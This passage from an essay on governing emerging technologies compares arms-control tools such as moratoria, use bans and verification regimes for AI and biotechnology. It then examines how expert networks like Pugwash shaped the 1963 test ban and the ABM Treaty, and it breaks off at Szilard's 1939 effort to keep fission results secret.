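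Computation is only an indirect measure of ability. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could reach that ability with an eighth of the computation, without having to tell anyone. Developers can also get new abilities from a model without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Daley adds that warning appeals to both sides only while neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

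**Funding limits** go further, because some work stops. Governments could agree not to pay for experiments like the one that made the H5N1 bird flu virus more contagious. This would work only if they could describe the experiments and most of the money for such work were public. AI does not meet the second condition. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) points out that AI's most consequential abilities are coming from private laboratories and startups. If the danger proves unreal, a funder can reverse its decision in the next budget, though the world will get some knowledge later than it could have, and research teams may have broken up in the meantime.

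A **moratorium** stops an activity regardless of who pays for it. To write a good one, governments have to know what they would need to learn before lifting it. In the central Arctic Ocean, for example, melting sea ice opened large areas to ships for the first time, and nobody knew how many fish were there. In October 2018 nine countries and the European Union agreed to keep commercial fishing fleets out of 2.8 million square kilometres, an area that NOAA Fisheries, the American fisheries agency, compares in size to the Mediterranean. Arctic Portal's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* summarises the terms. The moratorium took effect in June 2021 and lasts up to sixteen years, and it can be renewed for five years at a time. The parties run a joint research programme and meet at least every two years to review its findings. The American negotiator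 David Balton told ArcticToday, in *A long-awaited Central Arctic Ocean commercial fishing ban takes effect*, that the idea was to stop fishing from starting "at least until there's enough science".

This moratorium cost little because the area had no fishing industry to shut down. Its drafters also knew that the information they needed was about fish stocks. It is much harder to say in advance which finding would show that an unfamiliar technology is safe. If an agreement sets no condition beyond "until it is safe", any party that prefers the halt can dispute the evidence forever.

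To adopt a **framework convention**, the parties must agree that a problem exists and how they will return to it. This can commit them to very little, since they need never write a protocol if the danger proves unreal. But they may also fail to write one when the danger is real. The ozone convention had its protocol within thirty months, but the CCW, adopted in 1980, had none on blinding lasers until 1995. The pandemic agreement still lacks the annex it needs to operate.

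A **ban on one narrow use** is the firmest of these commitments, yet it can require less knowledge than a moratorium on a whole technology. Governments do not have to understand AI very well to agree that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States included this commitment in a 2023 declaration on military AI. Péczeli describes a proposal from researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that the United States, Russia and China keep their spacecraft at least 700 kilometres from one another's high-altitude satellites, some of which warn of nuclear attack. If the banned use turns out to be harmless, states have given up very little.

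Narrowing a ban can also save it when states cannot verify a broader one. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over on-site inspections to police a ban on all tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. But a ban that covers only use would not prevent accidents during development, such as a pathogen escaping from the laboratory that made it.

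Governments can put most of these commitments in a treaty or a political declaration. Péczeli finds that declarations are quicker to negotiate and easier to adjust, which suits a fast-changing technology. They are also easier to abandon, and they usually lack any means of verification.

### Vaynman and Volpe's theory of dual-use technology

Notification duties, moratoria and bans are worth more if states can check compliance. Almost every weapon has some civilian relative, so the label "dual-use" does not explain why states have managed to control nuclear reactors and not drones. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, explain it with two properties:

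- **Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely.
- **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors who look closely learn more about other things.

Together, these properties determine how severe the trade-off between transparency and security is. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies and examined what happened when states tried to limit them.

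| | Niche technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s. Best prospects for agreement | Tanks and combat aircraft. Agreement possible with restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology. Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons. A "dead zone" for agreement |

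Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be distinguished from space rockets. By 1962 American intelligence had located the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and sites for missiles. The United States therefore demanded inspections in the 1964 talks on a freeze, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s both countries had moved missiles into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman had credited this success to better satellites. On the newer account, these physical differences also made missiles easier to identify by satellite.

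A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so nuclear plants are harder to judge from outside and inspectors have to go in. States accept this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about their armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they raised no wider military objection.

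Tanks pose the opposite problem. They are easy to tell apart from civilian vehicles, but an inspector who counts them at an army base will also see much else there. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe dealt with this by restricting when and where inspectors could go.

Anti-satellite weapons present both difficulties. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s armies and businesses were using satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of superpower talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might expose secrets it needed to protect.

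The theory has few cases at its extremes, with two technologies in the best category and five in the dead zone. Poor relations between the superpowers could also explain some of the failures to reach agreements on space. But the same governments signed missile treaties in those years, which suggests the technology made a difference.

### Where synthetic biology and AI fall

Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology, including synthetic biology, in the dead zone. Daley illustrates the problem with the example of a fermenter that can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons and sits in a building full of commercial secrets. The only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

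Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the same category. This is a forecast, since their 24 cases exclude technologies that improve other weapons but are not weapons themselves. They give their reasons in a chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The same software can run a warehouse or a swarm of drones, and can switch between them quickly. To check what a model was for, inspectors would probably need its algorithms, training data and details of how its owner used it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to inspect general-purpose AI models the way the IAEA inspects reactors.

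This judgement depends on what an agreement tries to limit. Daley places the computing behind advanced AI somewhere between missiles and biotechnology, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar argument by the researcher Mauricio Baker that verification may be manageable if it focuses on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that several imperfect methods could work together, given enough political will.

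*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), however, notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements and objective standards, and that nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a country had declared its large training runs but still be unable to tell whether it had built dangerous AI.

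Synthetic biology may have a similar point of control. No agency could watch every fermenter, but laboratories order much of their DNA from specialised companies. Most of these companies voluntarily check their customers and the sequences ordered. Trager wants to make these checks compulsory worldwide, because a malicious buyer can otherwise go to one of the few companies that do not check. He also expects DNA printers to become cheap and widespread, in which case rules for the companies would cover a shrinking share of the DNA being made.

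Governments can also make a technology's military uses easier to distinguish from its civilian ones, as they did by accident with missiles. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies put military AI on separate hardware or mark it with a digital watermark, though they recognise that this would work only if nobody could gain a large, lasting advantage by cheating. They also suggest limiting what states do with a technology rather than what they possess. States can detect an attack more easily than a program, but only once the damage has started. That delay may be tolerable for cyber attacks, but not for a disaster that nobody could repair.

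### What five existing agreements show

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI by comparing five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate their controls on exports of arms and dual-use goods.

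They conclude that verification is essential. Their strongest evidence is the Soviet germ programme, which stayed secret until a scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. But inspectors did not uncover Iran's secret nuclear work either. An exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002, and the IAEA then went in and found that Iran had broken its obligations. Informants exposed both programmes, but only in Iran's case was there an official body that could establish the facts, and the Security Council imposed sanctions.

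Wasil and colleagues also credit the OPCW's power to carry out "challenge inspections", which a member can request at short notice and the accused state cannot refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has been carried out. The power may deter cheats, or members may be unwilling to use it.

Even agreements that provide for inspections are hard to enforce. The IAEA cannot punish anyone and reports to the Security Council, where five states have a veto. The OPCW can suspend a member's rights, and it did so to Syria in 2021 after Syria kept using chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria in the Council. Agreements between two states avoid this deadlock but depend on good relations between them. Russia halted inspections under New START, the last of the START treaties, in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.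 The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and, as Shaw and colleagues note, nothing replaced it.

Efforts to adapt rules to new technology have a mixed record. New START let either side raise "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" in a joint commission, which Péczeli thought could have brought some hypersonic weapons under the treaty. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can update its lists every year, but only by consensus. After invading Ukraine, Russia blocked updates, and other members had to write new controls outside the arrangement. They could not expel Russia because that also required consensus.

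The Biological Weapons Convention has a permanent staff of three, and its parties review it every five years. In 1991 they asked experts to examine possible verification measures. This work led to a protocol, which the United States rejected ten years later. An American ambassador said a country could still cheat by hiding significant work at undeclared sites, and the United States was also concerned about commercial secrets. Inspections would therefore have exposed too much unrelated activity without revealing enough about weapons, as Vaynman and Volpe would predict for a technology in the dead zone.

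### The danger of locking in a mistake

Critics of early rules worry that governments will get them wrong and then be unable to change them. This does happen. Two conventions on road traffic require every vehicle to have a driver who can control it, and lawyers now have to work out what that means for self-driving cars. A computation threshold for AI could become outdated much faster.

Who can change a rule matters more than whether the treaty has a review clause, which is the usual solution. The Wassenaar Arrangement had annual reviews and still stalled. The OPCW's executive council takes most of its decisions by a two-thirds vote, so one member cannot block them. Governments could let a technical body adjust a threshold by a similar vote without letting it change the treaty's aim. *Emergent Flexibility in Institutional Development* (2020) also finds that international institutions change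 in ways their designers never planned, so a mistake in the text is not always permanent.

An expiry date removes a bad rule more reliably, because the rule ends even if nobody can agree to end it, but it also removes good rules. The balloon ban lapsed in 1905, just as aircraft were becoming useful, and New START lapsed when relations between its parties were very poor. Expiry is a sensible default when the feared harm can be repaired. If the harm would be irreparable, it seems better to keep a limit until a specified majority votes to lift it, even though a mistaken limit will then last longer.

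Early rules can also delay useful technologies, but the loss is smaller if the rules are temporary. In the earlier example of five equally alarming technologies, controlling the one dangerous technology brought a gain of 50, but permanent control meant a loss of 20 for each technology, or 100 for all five. Suppose instead that a two-year moratorium means a loss of 4 per technology and gives experts time to find the dangerous one. The five moratoria then mean a loss of 20, and permanent control of the dangerous technology adds another 20, so the total loss of 40 is less than the gain of 50. The other four technologies arrive two years late. If the experts still cannot tell which technology is dangerous, governments have lost 20 and learned little, and they will be tempted to extend the moratoria.

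Agreements can compensate states for some of what they give up. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear power, and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry. Trager notes that critics of the nuclear bargain think it has backfired by giving some states the means to build weapons they would not otherwise have built.

The complaint that early rules favour incumbents is harder to answer, because that advantage often persuades incumbents to sign. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, kept India from buying sensitive technology until 2008. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", whose members would follow one set of rules and impose stricter ones on everyone else. They expect companies to join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms, for example, accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because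 exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. But Vaynman and Volpe concede that some such schemes could entrench the leading firms while appearing responsible.

Narrow scope helps a little. A duty that applies only to the largest training runs falls on the richest companies and exempts universities and startups. But as training becomes more efficient, small developers will be able to do more below the threshold. Governments will then have to either lower it, which brings newcomers under the rules, or accept that it no longer gives much warning.

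## How expert communities influence governments

To set a computation threshold or decide when a moratorium should end, governments need specialists who can explain the technology. Specialists have often also persuaded governments that there was a problem and designed the treaty to deal with it. Political scientists disagree about how much difference this makes. Experts may change what governments want, or they may only give governments respectable reasons for what they would have done anyway.

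The best-known theory comes from Peter Haas, who gave atmospheric scientists much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special journal issue, defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

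- **Values.** They agree on what is worth protecting, which gives them a reason to act.
- **Causal beliefs.** They agree on what produces the problem, and so on which policies would help.
- **Tests of validity.** They agree on what counts as good evidence in their field.
- **A policy aim.** They apply their skills to the same set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off.

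A profession usually lacks the shared values of an epistemic community. Economists share methods but want different things for society, though a school of economists, such as the Keynesians, can form an epistemic community. Members of lobbies and campaigns share interests or values but need not agree about causes. Haas expects that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on. This test can be hard to apply, since experts can usually find some reason to doubt an inconvenient result. In the dispute over whaling, Haas counts the whale biologists as an epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry as an interest group and the environmentalists as a lobbying coalition.

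Members of an epistemic community can also agree and be wrong. Haas says that they supply a consensus, which is not necessarily true, so evidence that experts influenced a government does not show that they were right. In the earlier example of five equally alarming technologies, experts helped only if they identified the dangerous one often enough.

### From uncertainty to policy

Haas's mechanism starts with officials who do not know how something works or what their choices will lead to, and whose success depends on what other states do. They need someone to explain a physical or social process and its likely consequences, which spies cannot do by reporting a rival's intentions. Officials often don't notice how little they understand until a crisis forces them to ask. Sometimes experts cause the shock themselves by publishing a discovery, as the British scientists did with the ozone hole.

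A crisis gives experts a chance to influence policy because leaders can no longer tell which policy will keep them in power or who their allies will be, and the usual procedures stop working. Experts can explain the problem's causes, connect it with other problems, work out who would gain and lose, and help to draft a policy. They may have the most influence when they narrow the options, since officials rarely examine every possible policy and tend to take the first acceptable one. For example, experts might convince a minister that three of five options would fail, leaving the minister to choose between the other two.

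Some of the experts then take posts in ministries, advisory committees and international secretariats. This helps their ideas outlast the crisis, because officials seldom reconsider an old choice until something goes wrong. The ideas also spread abroad through conferences, journals and joint research, and specialists in other countries bring them to their own governments. If several governments come to understand a problem the same way, they may find that their goals are compatible.

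Any of these steps can fail. Haas cites earlier research in which scientists had only slight and passing effects on American policy. Leaders may ask for advice to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes badly. They may also use the experts' statistics to defend waiting until someone else has to deal with the problem. Haas adds that experts consulted for these reasons sometimes push policy in a direction the leaders did not intend.

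Expert consensus may not produce an agreement, even when it reaches every government. When states negotiated over international commodity trade, new research led to the conclusion that cooperation would not benefit all of them, and the talks collapsed.

Nuclear weapons are a good test of the theory because scientists tried and failed to establish international control of them in 1945 and 1946, while a later network of experts is often credited with two treaties.

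### 1945–46: advice without a counterpart abroad

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project, led by the physicist James Franck, sent a report to the War Department. They argued that the United States could keep its lead for only a few years, because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. They also argued that if the country used the bomb on Japan without warning, it would start an arms race and lose the trust that international control required. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

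Within days, four senior physicists on an official advisory panel, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they could think of no demonstration of the bomb likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to using it against a military target. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Haas's theory can explain this failure. Officials were unsure about the physics, but they knew they wanted to end the war quickly. They also already had advisers, who disagreed with the scientists in Chicago.

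After the war, officials did not know what to do about atomic energy and asked for help. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on the subject, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired its panel of consultants. Oppenheimer, one of the consultants, taught the others nuclear physics. In the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, published in March 1946, the consultants proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. A state that opened its own mine or plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The consultants rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors, because the inspectors would constantly have to judge what a government meant to do with a dual-use plant.

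The consultants proposed an ingenious rule under which nobody would need to tell peaceful plants from military ones, which avoided the problem that Vaynman and Volpe later called low distinguishability.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added that no state should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy atomic bombs and then discuss controls. Neither government gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

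*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises two explanations of why the plan to end the American nuclear monopoly failed. Zaidi and Dafoe regard 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on a weapon. They attribute the failure to growing hostility between the powers, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

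Baruch's additions probably made the plan easier to reject, but even a milder version would have required Stalin, who had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, to stop while only Americans knew how to build a bomb. The United States could dismantle its bombs, but its scientists would still know how to make them.

The plan also lacked the last step of Haas's mechanism. American experts had defined the problem and their own government had listened to them, but there was no Soviet scientist who had taken part in their discussions and could explain to Stalin why the plan might serve Soviet interests. During the war, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had tried and failed to persuade Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union early. A Soviet participant might well have made no difference, since Stalin's physicists were in no position to argue with him about whether the country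 needed a bomb.

### Pugwash and unofficial diplomacy

Scientists from the two blocs began to meet regularly in July 1957, when 22 of them, from ten countries, gathered in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They were responding to a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had issued two years earlier, and to public alarm about radioactive fallout from hydrogen bomb tests. The Pugwash conferences have continued since, usually with little publicity.

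Meetings of this kind are called *track-two diplomacy*, which means unofficial talks between experts or former officials of different states, meant to prepare or support official talks. A physicist can suggest an idea that a government would have to disown, or ask a question that would sound like an offer if an ambassador asked it. However, the participants can't make commitments on behalf of their governments.

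Scientists were supposed to attend Pugwash as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, but governments interfered from the beginning. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of new research on Pugwash, describes how the Chinese government controlled its delegation to pursue its own interests. In the early 1960s, the US State Department forbade advisers to the American disarmament agency from seeking their own talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Members of the American group also sometimes kept in close contact with the White House because this gave them more credibility with foreign scientists.

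These ties to governments compromised the scientists' independence, but track-two talks would be useless without them, because an idea has to reach someone who can act on it. Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer, attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. His appointment is an example of the third step of Haas's mechanism, in which experts enter government. Not every national group had such connections. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes that the groups differed in their affiliations, methods and fundraising, so Pugwash could have influence with one government and none with another.

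### The test ban of 1963

Negotiations on a nuclear test ban had stalled over inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed reducing the number of inspections by having each country place sealed, automatic earthquake detectors on its territory and send the recordings abroad. That December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept three of these detector stations.

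So an idea from an unofficial meeting reached a head of government within three months, but it did not resolve the dispute over inspections. The treaty the two governments signed in August 1963 covered only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so it needed neither the detectors nor the inspectors.

Scientists may still have contributed to the treaty by explaining the dangers of fallout, which gave governments a reason to stop testing in the air. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to war over Cuba in October 1962, so both also had reason to want a visible improvement in relations. The test ban is good evidence that experts can get a proposal into official negotiations, but not that their proposal made the agreement possible.

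### Why a defence could be dangerous

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a better test of expert influence. It limited defences against missiles, and most people do not naturally think of a defence as a threat. If Soviet leaders came to see missile defences as a threat after hearing the argument from experts, they are less likely to have reached that view on their own.

Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, and each thinks that being hit by 20 would be intolerable. If one strikes first and destroys 60 of the other's missiles, the other still has 40, enough to retaliate intolerably, so neither side attacks.

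Now one side builds a defence that can stop 30 missiles. If the other side fired all 100 of its missiles, 70 would still get through. But if the side with the defence struck first and destroyed 60, only 10 of the remaining 40 would get through, and its leaders might think they could survive a war they had started. To restore its threat, the other side would need 125 missiles, so that 50 (40%) would survive a first strike and 20 would get past the defence. The defence therefore gives the other side a reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fire them early, before it loses them.

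In the same journal issue as Haas's article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler described how American specialists developed and spread such ideas. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories and models instead of experience. According to Adler, a community of American scientists and strategists worked out the theory, persuaded people in their own government and passed it on to Soviet colleagues. The two governments then wrote it into the ABM Treaty. Adler held that this community started within one country and later became international, and that other countries did not have to develop the theory themselves.

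Evangelista notes in the review forum that the Soviet participants at Pugwash did not initially accept the reasoning about deterrence, and that the Americans worked hard to convince them that missile defences should be limited. Soviet leaders were sceptical too. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and that offensive weapons were the problem. Five years later, his government signed a treaty that limited each country to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

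In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that the community succeeded because its members largely agreed on concrete policy goals, framed the public debate in ethical terms, and kept up links with both American officials and Soviet scientists. There had been no such links with the Soviet side in 1946.

The experts also had some influence through the American Congress. Many prominent scientists publicly opposed President Nixon's missile defence plan, and in August 1969 it survived in the Senate only after a tied vote. Even without accepting the scientists' theory, Nixon could see that Congress might cancel the programme and that he would do better to trade it for a Soviet concession first.

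### What the documents show

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista looked for evidence of expert influence in Moscow. He used the archives of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the foreign ministry, and interviewed activists and policymakers. He concluded that transnational networks of scientists, doctors and peace researchers at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy. They supplied information and ideas to a closed society, which encouraged moderate responses over hard-line ones. His cases include nuclear testing and missile defence.

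The documents are better evidence of access than of influence on decisions. In the review forum, Evangelista describes as particularly valuable a September 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. Millionshchikov wrote it four months after the ABM Treaty was signed to persuade his superiors to keep supporting the group, so he had a strong incentive to exaggerate what Pugwash had achieved. The archives as a whole also disappointed Evangelista somewhat, and his interviewer recorded in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interview notes, that they contained less than one might hope.

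Much of the older history of Pugwash has a similar weakness, because Joseph Rotblat, a founder, wrote a good deal of it. More recent historians have studied how the national groups worked and how governments tried to use them. In 2019 the historian Lodovica Clavarino still considered the effect of Pugwash on states' military policies a subject for future research.

After President Reagan announced a plan for a space-based missile defence in 1983, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov organised a committee of scientists within the Soviet Academy of Sciences to study the question and talk to Americans. Roald Sagdeev, who later chaired the committee, led several studies of how the Soviet Union should respond. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, these studies recommended against copying the American programme because countermeasures could defeat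 a space-based defence much more cheaply. The Soviet Union never built a comparable system.

### Three rival explanations

States may already have wanted the agreements that experts recommended. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the ABM Treaty succeeded because its supporters could use it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. Someone who wanted to slow the other side down could support the treaty without accepting the scientists' theory.

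The United States and the Soviet Union signed a later treaty, START I, in 1991. In its preamble, they recognised that strengthening "strategic stability" was in the interests of both. But *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that each government had its own idea of stability and used it to promote its own agenda. An expert community can therefore give two governments a common vocabulary without giving them common beliefs. That may be enough for a treaty, though it is a weaker effect than Adler claims.

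A second possibility is that leaders choose experts who already agree with them. Suppose that five of ten leaders want a treaty, and that all ten appoint advisers who share their views. The advisers' opinions will perfectly predict which leaders seek a treaty, even if the advice influences none of them. Leaders can also remove experts who disagree. In 1973 Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee after scientists connected with it had publicly opposed his missile defence and a supersonic airliner he supported.

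A third explanation is cost and parity. By 1972 missile defences looked expensive and easy to overwhelm. The Soviet Union had also roughly caught up with the United States in nuclear forces, so it could accept limits without accepting inferiority, which it could not have done in 1946. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other.

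Explanations based on ideas have had little serious competition. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that research on the end of the Cold War included dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy, but only a few bare accounts of the economic pressures. This does not show that economics mattered more. Popular accounts have a different bias. According to the publisher's description of *Unarmed Forces*, many people think the activists had a negligible influence and that the Reagan administration deserves sole credit for ending the Cold War.

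Cost and expert advice can also influence a government's decision together. A shortage of money gave Soviet leaders a reason not to copy Reagan's programme, and Sagdeev's studies addressed whether they would be safe without copying it. If the studies had concluded that only a Soviet space defence would work, the government might have found the money, as it had for other weapons.

### How to tell the explanations apart

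Each explanation implies that historians should find something different in the records.

| Explanation | What the records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts changed leaders' minds | Leaders reject an idea, hear the case for it from experts, then adopt it while costs and the military balance stay much the same | Leaders held the view before they met the experts |
| States already wanted the deal | Instructions to seek the deal are older than the experts' proposal | The government had recently refused the same terms in similar circumstances |
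| Leaders chose experts who agreed | Advisers gain and lose their posts according to their opinions | A leader follows advice that contradicts the leader's earlier position |
| Cost and parity decided it | Policy follows budgets and missile numbers, whoever is advising | Governments under the same pressures, but with different advice, choose differently |

Kosygin's change of position partly fits the first row. In 1967 he rejected the idea that missile defences were harmful, so the Soviet government had not always wanted the deal. But costs and the military balance also changed over the next five years. The Soviet Union built hundreds of missiles, and the United States decided to build its own defence. The comparison between 1946 and 1972 has the same flaw, because by 1972 American scientists had Soviet counterparts and the Soviet Union had parity. To separate the scientists' influence from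 the effect of costs and the military balance, historians would need records of Soviet leaders' private discussions between 1967 and 1971. These could show whether the leaders used the scientists' reasoning when they had no need to impress Americans.

To answer such questions, Haas recommends that researchers identify a community's members and their beliefs, trace what they did, and work out which policies the government would plausibly have adopted without them. He also recommends comparing countries or agencies where the experts were active with others where they were not, and comparing the periods before and after their involvement. Few researchers have used this demanding method. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of the research concentrated on groups of scientists and on single cases. A study of one success cannot show how often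 governments fail to act even when experts are prominent.

Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that supporters of disarmament had considerable influence on Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989, as the Soviet political system opened up, they became freer to argue for their policies but less effective at getting the government to carry them out. This decline suggests that access to a powerful leader had mattered, because if cost alone had decided Soviet policy, their proposals should have done better as the economy got worse. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a collapsing state has trouble carrying out any policy.

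Experts probably had more influence on what the ABM Treaty limited than on whether the superpowers made a deal. Parity and cost gave both governments reasons to limit something, and the scientists' theory explained why it should be defences, which a government might otherwise have given up last. This is a smaller role than Adler gives them, but still an important one, since a treaty that limited the wrong thing could have left both countries less safe.

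### When experts disagree

In Haas's theory, officials are most likely to listen to experts when the officials themselves are uncertain, and experts are most persuasive when they agree. This is a problem for early agreements, because experts are often uncertain about a new technology too. Haas accepts that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments tend to decide on political grounds. The scientists who advised on the test ban faced this problem. Famous physicists took both sides, and Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, told the Senate in 1963 that the treaty would harm American security.

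Public quarrels between experts can do lasting damage to their field. In 2003 the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued in print about whether machines could assemble products molecule by molecule. Stix and Maas think that the dispute left the public with a caricature of nanotechnology, and that researchers in the field missed a chance to interest politicians in developing it responsibly. When experts are visibly divided, officials may begin to treat them as competing lobbies.

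Stix and Maas suggest that experts borrow an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical measure without agreeing on why it is right. They recommend it to researchers who disagree about whether present or future harms of AI deserve more attention. The ABM Treaty, which had a mixture of supporters, looks like an example among governments. But people who support a measure for different reasons may stop agreeing on it when circumstances change, and experts who hide a real disagreement to appear united may mislead the officials who rely on them.

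### Who pays the experts, and who hears them

Scientists who advise governments often need their support. Soviet scientists could not attend Pugwash without official backing, and party control in Czechoslovakia ruled out independent participation. This dependence caused suspicion that hurt Western scientists too. The staff of a US Senate subcommittee investigated Pugwash in 1961. Pugwash's harshest American critics called it a communist front, while Soviet hard-liners thought it served Western imperialism.

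Experts who depend on a company or government do not always say what it wants. Haas points out that atmospheric scientists employed by industry stood by their findings about ozone even when these went against their company's immediate interests. C. Everett Koop, the US surgeon general under Reagan, personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it on medical grounds. Haas also discusses research on a form of dependence that is harder to detect, the influence of funders on which questions scientists study. An expert can report honestly on a danger that a sponsor has paid to have studied, while another danger goes unstudied.

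Governments also listen to some experts and not others. In Haas's account, the training and reputation that give members of an epistemic community access to officials also keep other people out of the debate. Critics have objected that handing decisions to specialists leaves the public with less say. Within Pugwash, the American and Soviet delegates of the 1960s assumed that both sides would keep nuclear weapons to deter each other, and discussed how to make deterrence safer. The Japanese scientists, whose country had suffered two nuclear attacks, wanted to abolish the weapons. The superpowers had the arsenals and the negotiators, and the ABM Treaty followed the reasoning of their experts. The treaty was a success by the American scientists' standards, but for the Japanese it protected the system of deterrence they had come to Pugwash to end.

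## Scientists who restrain their own research: from fission to mirror life

The physicists at Pugwash could advise governments about missiles but could not stop anyone from building them. Scientists have more power earlier, while a technology is still an experiment and only they know how to carry it out. They can agree not to do some experiments or publish some results, as physicists tried to do in 1939, molecular biologists in 1974 and synthetic biologists in 2024. Such an agreement binds only the scientists who make it, so it is unlikely to last unless governments, or others with authority over the remaining scientists, adopt it.

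### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany and was working in New York, realised that if each split released enough neutrons to split other nuclei, the process could sustain itself and might power a bomb. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris working on the same question, and suggested that physicists might need to withhold their results. A month later Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who had similar results at Columbia University, disliked secrecy but agreed to hold his paper back.

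Joliot-Curie's group published anyway, reporting the neutrons in *Nature* in March. Szilard and Fermi soon released their own papers. In April the Paris group estimated that each split produced about 3.5 neutrons, enough for a chain reaction. By the end of the month, German scientists had alerted their education ministry and their army.

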